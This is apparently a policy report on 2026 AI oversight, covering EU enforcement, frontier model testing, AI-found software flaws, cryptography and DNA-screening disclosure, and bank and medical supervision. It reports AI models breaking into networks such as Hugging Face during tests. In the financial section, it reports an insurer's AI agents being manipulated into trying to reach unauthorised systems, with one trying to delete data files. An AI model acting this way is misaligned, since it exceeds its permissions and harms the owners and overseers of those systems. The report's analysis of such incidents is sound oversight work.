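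On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), far more than the US framework or the White House accord covers.

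The first serious dispute concerns intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the intrusions. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report.

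Legal experts disagree over whether the Act applies. One difficulty may be that it mainly governs models that companies put on the EU market, while these intrusions happened during tests. If the Commission loses this argument, it could supervise a model once it is on sale in the EU but not during earlier tests, for example in California, when the model might already be dangerous.

On 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines would take much longer. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened a case against the social network X within months but fined no platform in the first year.

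Staffing is also a limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a request. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030.

### Voluntary access or legal powers

Voluntary access can be fast. OpenAI changed the launch of GPT-5.6 after a request from officials, whereas the EU passed a law, allowed a year's grace period and sent formal questions, and had still only reached the stage of assessing some replies. Testers may also learn more when access is voluntary, because a developer that wants help will explain how its model works, offer a version without safeguards and let its engineers answer questions. A developer answering a legal demand may send only the documents listed.

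Skilled testers are scarce, and they seem to matter more than the legal basis for their work. The UK institute has no enforcement powers but produced the most informative public finding of the three systems. It has about eight times the US centre's budget and can publish what it finds.

When access is voluntary, a developer can refuse it. Companies that have something to hide or spend little on safety are the most likely to refuse, so the models that testers see may be safer than the ones they don't. Government testers, like private evaluators, may also soften a report to keep their access. The AI Office's experience in the autumn is the clearest evidence that governments need legal powers. Two of the developers most willing to work with governments had volunteered documents, but the Office still found that it needed to compel them to provide more.

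A government can use legal powers to test models without discouraging candour if it keeps the testers separate from the enforcers. A testing institute could have a legal right to examine every frontier model before release, while the regulator received only its conclusion and any evidence of serious danger or deceit. Developers would then have less reason to hide minor flaws from the testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening the US order by basing decisions on verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions. That would require publishing at least a summary of each test, even if the benchmark stayed secret.

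When the Commerce Department removed Mythos and Fable, it showed that it could act within days. But without clear rules, other developers could learn from the decision only that refusing a request was risky, not what would make their own models too dangerous to sell.

### Cooperation between testing institutes

Governments could save money and cover more models by dividing the tests among themselves. The EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is working on common ways to test and document models, according to Christoph. It grew out of a network of AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

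Testing institutes have to address methods first, because small choices can change a result. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10% of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt has a 10% chance of seeing a success, while one that allows ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Unless both institutes state how many attempts they allowed, their governments may think one of them tested a much more dangerous model.

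Exchanging models and results is harder. The US and UK institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in 2024, but the new US benchmark is classified. Conner says it is unclear whether the US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and Axios could not establish whether those governments could become trusted partners. If they cannot, the UK institute could lose early access to the models it is best equipped to test. Some developers have made their own arrangements, such as Anthropic's offer to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

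China is not a member of the network, although the best open-weight models are Chinese. The institutes can test those models only after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has been considering a wider agreement now that the US midterm elections are over.

The two largest systems could also conflict. The US order allows nondisclosure terms on covered models, while Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to any general-purpose model on the EU market. If the US terms barred a developer from showing a model to foreign officials, the developer might have to break its agreement with the US, disobey the Commission, or keep the model out of the EU.

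## Coordination by issue: software flaws and biological misuse

When an AI model finds a flaw in the software that stores a hospital's records, only the people who maintain that software can repair it, so the model's developer has to reach them before an attacker with a similar model finds the same flaw. Coordination is harder with biological weapons, because a developer may see a suspicious question and a laboratory supplier may see a suspicious order, but usually nobody sees both.

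### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers report flaws through a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a free software library that many hospital products use to display X-rays.

1. The finder privately tells the maintainer, the person or company responsible for the code.
2. The maintainer reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
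3. The maintainer writes, tests and releases a repair, called a patch.
4. The finder publishes the details once users have had time to install the patch, or when a deadline passes without one. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue that security teams consult.

The deadline for publishing a flaw is a compromise. It gives the maintainer time to repair the flaw before publication reveals it to attackers, and it discourages careless maintainers from ignoring the report. For years, many finders set the deadline at 90 days.

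AI is making a 90-day deadline for disclosing software flaws look too long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in 2027, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw (Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). If the chance of a second discovery is 2% a week, it is 23% over 90 days and 8% over 30. At 10% a week, the figures are 74% and 36%. But a shorter deadline protects users only if the maintainer can fix the flaw in time, since otherwise the flaw is exposed sooner without a fix.

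Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets out other courtesies. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic states in the report that AI found the flaw, includes a draft patch when it has one, and contacts a project before sending a large batch of reports.

International standards cover how to receive a report of a software flaw and how to investigate and repair it. In July 2026, security agencies in the US, UK and the Netherlands, with Japan's response team, issued joint guidance on disclosure, as Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* notes. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the standards, objects in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that the guidance leaves out the standard on repair, where most of the difficulty now lies.

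### The backlog of AI-found flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and keeps a public ledger of what it finds there. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
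|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight from Anthropic to maintainers and may include false alarms.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck drew a harsher conclusion from the ledger. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total between early September and early November but marked only 15 more as fixed.

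Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts. The count of 629 includes every flaw for which the maintainer has released a patch, even if the maintainer never answered Anthropic, while only 217 flaws are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers have therefore repaired about 12% of the reported flaws by the first count and 4% by the second. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also repair flaws in their own products without adding them to the ledger, so neither count covers the whole project. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which gives it a reason to criticize a competitor's numbers, but even by the higher count, nearly nine in ten reported flaws have no patch.

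Both the developers who report software flaws and the maintainers who handle the reports are short of people. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had too few people to check what its models found. The new service lets maintainers ask for a free scan and sort the results themselves. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings.

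This moves the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool that a great many programs use to transfer data. His project had published 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. It judged that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, and it had yet to judge the other nine. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are valid, but this figure covers only the 17% that outside firms had reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

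AI can help with repairs too, but less reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six complex flaws. The patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. These models are no longer the newest, and current ones may do better, but a maintainer would still have to check their patches.

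### Why ranking matters more than finding

Attackers seem to use very few of the flaws that AI finds. By early November 2026, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 of the year's 93,450 CVE entries and knew of attacks that used only two of those 442, about 0.5%.

Suppose a group of maintainers receives 100 valid reports a week and can fix 40. The backlog grows by 60 a week and reaches 3,120 after a year. If they work in order of arrival, a report that arrives at the end of that year will wait 78 weeks.

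Suppose also that attackers will use 1.4% of the reported flaws, a more cautious figure than VulnCheck's 0.5%. About 73 of the year's 5,200 reports then describe dangerous flaws. The table compares ways to reduce the number of these left open. In the last row, the maintainers fix the 40 reports that look most dangerous each week, and these include 80% of the truly dangerous flaws.

| Reports a week | Fixes a week | Order of work | Dangerous flaws reported in a year | Fixed | Left open |
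|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | As they arrive | 73 | 29 | 44 |
| 200 | 40 | As they arrive | 146 | 29 | 117 |
| 100 | 80 | As they arrive | 73 | 58 | 15 |
| 100 | 40 | Most dangerous first | 73 | 58 | 15 |

Doubling the number of reports leads to no extra repairs of dangerous flaws, while good ranking leads to as many as doubling the repair staff would. But both percentages are only assumptions, and ranking this well is difficult. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If 91 of 100 reports are labeled urgent, the label barely helps anyone choose which 40 to repair.

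The share of flaws that attackers use could also rise. Many flaws go unused because writing an attack takes skill and time, and AI reduces the need for both. Others may have gone unused because someone fixed them first, so a low rate of use among the flaws Anthropic found does not show that those flaws were harmless.

### How Gold Eagle works

Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse, is meant to manage this queue for the whole country. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026 in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409. Section 3 of the same order set up the voluntary testing of frontier models. The Treasury had 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to the Federal Register text, its tasks are to coordinate the search for flaws, find and validate them, and set priorities for repairing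 them and distributing patches.

The White House (2026) announced the launch of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI cyber threats, on 14 July. It credited "open-source software partners" and operators of critical infrastructure with helping to build it, but named none of them. The Treasury manages the clearinghouse, and an official told reporters that models including Mythos would search for software flaws (CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*).

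K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes much of the path a finding takes. Suppose a bank's AI tool finds the flaw in the X-ray library, which the bank uses for scanned cheques.

1. The bank chooses to submit a report. Nothing obliges it to.
2. Gold Eagle's software combines the report with others about the same flaw and ranks it.
3. If the flaw seems important enough, Gold Eagle passes it to VINCE, an online system that Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center has run since 2020.
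4. The center's analysts bring the maintainer and the makers of affected products together in VINCE to agree on a repair and a publication date.
5. Once a patch exists, the clearinghouse is supposed to help it reach those who need it most.

Sector groups such as the banks' and hospitals' ISACs could help with the last step. Many of the middle steps are well tested, since the center has coordinated disclosures since 1988 and CISA already used VINCE. The new parts are the AI sorting and the link between agencies.

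The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but it gave no figures. The administration does not appear to have published since then how many flaws the clearinghouse has handled or helped to fix.

### The criticisms of August 2026

A month after the launch, most of the security experts Cybersecurity Dive asked doubted that the clearinghouse would do much to improve the search for flaws. Moussouris pointed out that it can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants, and other researchers will go on scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers. The queue described above also suggests that using Mythos to find more flaws will lengthen it unless the clearinghouse adds people to fix them.

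The experts also worried about staffing. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center does not have the money for enough analysts, and reports could wait weeks or months. A database of unrepaired flaws would also attract hackers, who could break into one system instead of a thousand.

Other objections concerned who is in charge. The Treasury has little experience coordinating disclosure, while maintainers have known the center and CISA for years. Alex Stamos, a security executive, wanted the government to rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships, rather than create a new body. Private efforts also overlap with the new body: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat all started at about the same time.

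*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a warning that submitting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 information-sharing law may protect the bank, but K&L Gates notes that a report sent through a university's system might not count as sharing with the federal government.

The Internet Governance Project opposes a central clearinghouse. It points to CISA's automated exchange for sharing signs of cyberattacks, which lost 65% of its participants between 2020 and 2024. By the end of that period, one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. The Project prefers efforts like Glasswing, which give defenders direct access to the models. The exchange's decline is a good reason to be cautious about voluntary schemes. Glasswing is a weaker example, because by November open-source maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws it found.

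The experts were most hopeful about removing duplicate reports before they reach maintainers and about telling operators which patches to install first. Unlike a volunteer maintainer, the government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting. At a conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

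A flaw in the X-ray library may be urgent for a hospital whose scanners depend on it and trivial for a bank that keeps it on one isolated computer. Moussouris therefore argues that even with a good national ranking, each organization must decide its own order of repairs. She also wants the government to record how long repairs take now, because otherwise nobody could tell whether Gold Eagle made them faster.

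### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Coordinated disclosure depends on somebody being able to write a patch. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported flaws with no single maintainer. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or disclosed what |
|---|---|
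| "Recent months" | The two companies find the weaknesses and tell the US government |
| By 3 December | The US tells Britain's National Cyber Security Centre through classified channels |
| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use |
| 3 December | The British centre confirms that the discovery is new and valid |
| 5 December | The companies publish a joint statement |

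In that statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop such attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

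Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, neither of which affected systems in use. In late November, the company published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the newer standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government (Matishak and Martin, 2026, in *Feds*). This pattern makes sense because details help attackers most when the target is in daily use.

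Because of this secrecy, though, a hospital cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. The NSA published a list of encryption methods, including some that protect websites, to remove from the most sensitive government networks, but it did not say that anyone had weakened them. Outsiders also cannot check the companies' claim that they reported promptly, because the dates are secret. The British confirmation helps because it comes from an agency that did not make the discovery, but it establishes only that the finding is real.

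The repair will be slow because everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain still expects its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, although newer methods already protect about 70% of the country's internet traffic. US agencies have until 2035 to finish. Delay matters even if nobody can break the old methods yet because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later.

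### Who can stop biological misuse

Making a biological weapon requires both knowledge and materials, and different organisations control access to each. DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, almost always for legitimate research. Many compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, using software they may buy from a specialist.

| Who | Control | What they usually cannot see |
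|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Refuse dangerous requests, filter answers, ban users | What a user orders from a laboratory supplier |
| DNA synthesis companies | Check the order and the customer, and refuse to supply | What the customer asked an AI model, or ordered elsewhere |
| Makers of screening tools | Update the software that recognises dangerous orders | Threats that nobody has told them about |
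| Governments | Require screening, investigate suspects, share intelligence | Most chats and orders, unless a company reports them |

These controls back each other up. If a jailbreak gets past the developer's filter, the synthesis company may still refuse the order. It can also stop someone who used an open-weight model, which the developer can no longer control.

Refusing a suspicious customer helps less if other synthesis companies don't know about it, because the customer can try one of them. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 therefore proposed a way for these companies to share information about potentially malicious customers. To avoid violating antitrust law, each company would then have to decide for itself whether to supply the customer. The plan also called for federally funded institutions to buy only from companies that screen.

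Linking AI developers to DNA synthesis companies would be harder. Developers see many worrying questions from students and novelists, and sending all their names to these companies would violate their privacy for little benefit. A narrower rule could have developers report only users they have banned after a human review, and send those reports to a public authority that can investigate.

### The screening repair of 2023 to 2025

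In 2023 a group led by Microsoft researchers found a gap in DNA screening and got it largely repaired before publishing the details. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) describes the work.

Screening tools look for sequences that resemble known dangers. AI protein-design tools, which scientists use to develop medicines, can propose versions of a protein that look different but might still work. Researchers used such tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, then tested whether four screening tools would flag them. Some missed many of the altered versions. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

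The researchers treated the gap as a security team would a serious software flaw. They told the tools' makers and other biosecurity specialists in confidence, and worked with them on updates for about ten months. Afterwards the tools caught, on average, about 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to keep working.

About 3% of those versions still got through. This is not the share of attempted attacks that would succeed, because a protein predicted to work may not, and making a weapon takes much more than a sequence. The 97% catch rate applies only at companies that screen and have installed the update. The tools also need retesting as protein-design software improves, just as an AI developer's safeguards do.

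Stricter screening can create a backlog of orders for experts to review. Suppose a company receives 10,000 harmless orders a week and its software wrongly flags 1% of them, leaving experts with 100 to review. If an update raises the rate to 2%, they have 200. A company with too few experts would then ship orders late or check them carelessly, so toolmakers have to track false alarms as well as missed threats.

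Other scientists needed the data to check the results, but the same data could help someone evade screening, a problem that software researchers seldom face. The journal agreed to an unusual arrangement in which the article gives the general method and findings, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and code in tiers according to their danger. The organisation reviews who is requesting access and why, and those it approves must accept conditions on use.

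### Who can fix each problem, and how fast

| Problem | Who can fix it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one program | Its maintainer, and then every user who installs the patch | Anthropic will allow 30 to 45 days from 2027; most of its reports are still open |
| Weakness in common cryptography | Everyone who uses it | Months for the two AI companies, years for most others |
| Jailbreak that yields biological help | The developer, if it runs the model itself | Possibly the same day; never for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded |
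| Gap in DNA screening | A few makers of screening tools, and then the companies that use them | About ten months for the 2023 gap |

The screening repair involved four tools, whereas Anthropic's reports went to 680 software projects. The small group of people working on the repair already shared a goal, and they could meet, test each other's updates and keep a secret for months. The maintainers of 680 projects cannot coordinate this way, and many of them have no staff and never asked for the reports. A clearinghouse would help them more than it would help the makers of screening tools, provided it sent them fewer and better reports.

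How quickly a flaw is fixed depends on the last person who has to act. A maintainer might patch the X-ray library in a day, but a hospital may wait months to install the patch because it cannot switch off its scanners. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can now use AI to write an attack within minutes of a flaw's discovery. Attackers can also study a new patch to learn what it repairs. This puts hospitals that are slow to update in more danger than before the patch came out, so the warning released with it should also explain how to limit the damage until they install it.

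Software flaws and biological misuse also need different rules on secrecy. Once most users have installed a patch, publishing the details of a flaw does little harm and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. A method for evading DNA screening stays dangerous as long as some suppliers screen badly, so a fixed deadline for full publication would be unwise. Tiered access suits it better, but someone has to pay for reviewing access requests, and the reviews must continue for years after the original researchers have moved on.

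## Coordination by sector: finance and medicine

If a bank's language model wrongly refuses someone a loan, the banking regulator can question the bank's managers, read its records and make it change how it lends. The regulator usually has much less power over the company that trained the model. Medicine has a similar gap. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees companies that make medical devices, including some software that sorts patients by urgency. A developer whose general-purpose model runs inside such a product is normally just a supplier to the device's maker.

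US authorities mostly expect banks and device makers to control their suppliers through tests and contracts. The EU and the UK have also given financial regulators direct powers over a few technology suppliers.

### How US banks manage model risk

Banks were using statistical models to predict defaults long before language models existed, and a wrong or misused model can cost them a lot of money. US regulators issued guidance on this "model risk" in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other federal bank regulators issued jointly. It describes four main practices:

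- **Inventory:** the bank keeps a record of the models it uses or is developing. It looks at them together as well as singly, because several models that rely on the same data can all go wrong at once.
- **Validation:** before first use, the bank normally examines a model's design and compares its output with real results. If it urgently needs the model sooner, it can limit its use or watch it more closely.
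- **Monitoring:** the bank keeps checking the model as customers and markets change, and adjusts or rebuilds it if it stops working well.
- **Effective challenge:** experts question the model. They need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a bank's 2,000 borrowers will default, which is 60 people, but 90 do. Chance alone would usually change the number by no more than about 15, so unless a recession has hit many borrowers at once, the model is probably wrong. The bank may have to wait a year or more to find out. If the developer updates its model every three months, it will have released several newer versions by then.

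A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are new and changing fast. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects banks to cover generative AI through their other risk management practices, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

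Banks may increase their use of AI before regulators issue more specific guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said they "may consider expanding" their use of generative AI and agents for material financial decisions. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) adds that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks manage the risks of AI models, which is usually an early step towards new guidance.

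The old principles still help with a language model. For example, a bank should validate a product it buys even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The bank can do much of this by testing the model on the bank's own past cases, but it then needs to know when the model changes.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers both banks and their technology suppliers. A bank must keep a register of its technology contracts, plan how to leave important suppliers, and report major technology incidents to its regulator. European authorities can designate a supplier as critical, which lets them demand information, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection risks daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. If a supplier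 ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

In November 2025 the EU designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and IBM, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on that first list. In January 2026 British and European regulators agreed to cooperate on overseeing such companies.

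The UK designated its first critical third parties in July 2026. In *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority oversee them jointly. Verdict reports that the four companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. A cloud failure in October 2025 had disrupted many financial companies at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

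FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but the government designated them for their cloud and other technology services. This matters because the UK regime concentrates on operational disruption. An update could make a model reject a larger number of creditworthy borrowers while every server runs normally. Designating OpenAI would give regulators a contact and a source of information, but they would also need rules that count a serious loss of accuracy as an incident.

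### The Financial Stability Board's practices

On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published the final version of its 12 voluntary sound practices on AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that, after a consultation, the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

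The eleventh practice covers cybersecurity and other technology risks. In the June 2026 consultation draft of this practice, the Board called on financial companies to share information securely about AI incidents, near misses, and "deteriorating or unusual performance", for example through an ISAC. This is broader than most legal duties to report. A bank could warn others that a model had begun to misread payslips, even if nobody had attacked the model and no customer had yet lost money. The final report describes a case that would also be worth sharing, in which a life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

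The twelfth practice concerns outside suppliers. The June draft warned that banks rely on a few companies at several levels, including chips, cloud services and models. A bank might keep a second developer's model in reserve and later discover that both models run on the same cloud. The reserve would still help after a bad update to the first model, but a cloud failure would disable both.

The draft's other fallback is to continue the work by hand. A bank that receives 9,000 loan applications a month needs about 29 loan officers if each can handle 15 applications a day (9,000/(15 × 21 working days)). If it has kept only five since it adopted the model, they could handle less than a fifth of the applications.

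The draft also describes a danger that even a good exit plan cannot address. If many banks rely on the same model, they may all react to bad news in the same way, for instance by selling the same assets, and so make a market fall worse. Only an authority that knows which models many banks use could see this risk building up.

The draft also acknowledged that suppliers may change a model without adequate notice, and that reverting to the old version can be difficult or impossible. Some large international banks now have contracts that require notice of changes, check suppliers' release notes for unapproved AI features, and schedule regular reassessments. If a supplier will not disclose enough, the bank can do more testing, restrict the model to less important work, or choose not to use it. A small bank is less likely to get such contract terms, but the draft allows several banks to pool resources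 for one audit of a supplier.

The practices will have the most effect where national regulators adopt them in their supervision. The GFMA (2026), an association for large financial companies, asked that the practices not become prescriptive rules. Its concern about small, low-risk uses is reasonable, but a shared warning system works better if companies cannot opt out.

Financial authorities also want models to be safer when they are released. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, FSB chair Andrew Bailey called on authorities to support the "safe and responsible" release of models (FSB, 2026). Most financial regulators have no say in when a developer releases a model, so they depend on the bodies that test frontier models.

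### Approving medical changes in advance

A device maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With software that improves as it learns from new data, this could mean an application for every improvement. In 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device itself. The maker can later make any change the plan covers without applying again. FDA guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

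- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** the data and tests it will use, the results a new version must achieve, and how it will introduce the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose the plan for a triage product lets the maker retrain it on data from more hospitals. Each new version must catch at least 95% of urgent cases and wrongly mark no more than 20% of the others as urgent. The maker can release a version that catches 96% and wrongly marks 18%, but not one that catches only 93%. If the plan covers only adults, the maker has to apply again before offering the product for children.

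The FDA accepts the standard in advance, so it is clear that the standard came before the test results. With GPT-6.1 Astra, that order is uncertain. The FDA can also check later whether the maker followed the standard.

However, the plan assumes that the device maker decides when its model changes. A maker that builds on a general-purpose model may not know what the developer will change next, so it can hardly describe the change to the FDA in advance. It could stay on a fixed version and run its own tests before moving to a new one. It would then need a contract that keeps the old version available during those tests and any FDA review, since the FDA may have to review a change that falls outside the plan.

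Some hospital tools have no such plan because the FDA does not regulate them as devices. US law excludes certain software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. If a hospital connects a general chatbot to its own systems, there may be no device maker watching for updates.

### What injury reports and recalls miss

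Once a medical device is on sale, its maker generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report a death to both the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker. They can report malfunctions but do not have to.

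*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's database of these reports for about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the system was inadequate for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. The system is better suited to reporting a pump that stops working than a model that becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data. If software fails to mark a tumour and a doctor misses it too, the hospital may record a missed diagnosis without suspecting the software.

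In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had recorded only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. At that rate, a hospital where a model harmed seven patients would record one case on average, which would look like bad luck. The study was not about AI, but staff may find AI errors even harder to recognise.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This supports more testing on patients before sale, but a recall count also depends on how hard a company looks for faults and how many hospitals use the device. The 890 devices without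 recalls may include safe products, unused ones and some with faults nobody has noticed.

### One update in a bank and a hospital

Suppose a developer updates a model that a US bank and a US hospital both rely on. Nine in ten of the documents it reads are short, and its error rate on these falls from 6% to 4%. On long documents the rate rises from 6% to 12%, because the new version tends to overlook information near the end. The overall rate still falls from 6% to 4.8% (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12%), so the developer sees an improvement.

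The bank uses the model to assess loan applications. When an applicant mentions a new job on the last page, the model overlooks the income and recommends a refusal. The hospital uses a triage product that a device maker built on the same model. When a patient mentions chest pain at the end of a long message, the product may mark the message as routine.

| | Bank | Hospital and device maker |
|---|---|---|
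| **What to retest** | Past applications with known results, including long ones; refusal rates for different groups; whether the reasons given for refusals are true | Past messages that clinicians have ranked, including long ones; the share of urgent cases missed; whether nurses still catch errors |
| **What they need from the developer** | Advance notice, a version number, a list of changes and known weaknesses, and a way back to the old version | The same, plus enough detail for the device maker to judge whether its change plan covers the update |
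| **What they must report** | Its main reasons to each refused applicant; a serious disruption of its computer systems to its regulator within 36 hours | A death to the FDA and the device maker; a serious injury to the device maker, which tells the FDA |
| **What may go unreported** | A rise in wrong refusals while all systems are running | A delay that a nurse notices in time |

The bank will find the fault hard to see in its results because it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. To detect it, the bank would have to ask loan officers to reread a sample of refusals that includes enough long applications.

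The hospital does learn about some of its mistakes, but slowly. Suppose it receives 50 long, urgent messages a month and the error rates above apply to them. The update raises the average number of missed cases from three to six. Even the old version would miss six or more by chance in about one month in 13, so a month with six missed cases would give the hospital little reason for alarm. If 20 such hospitals pooled their figures, the monthly total would rise from about 60 to 120, which chance could not plausibly explain.

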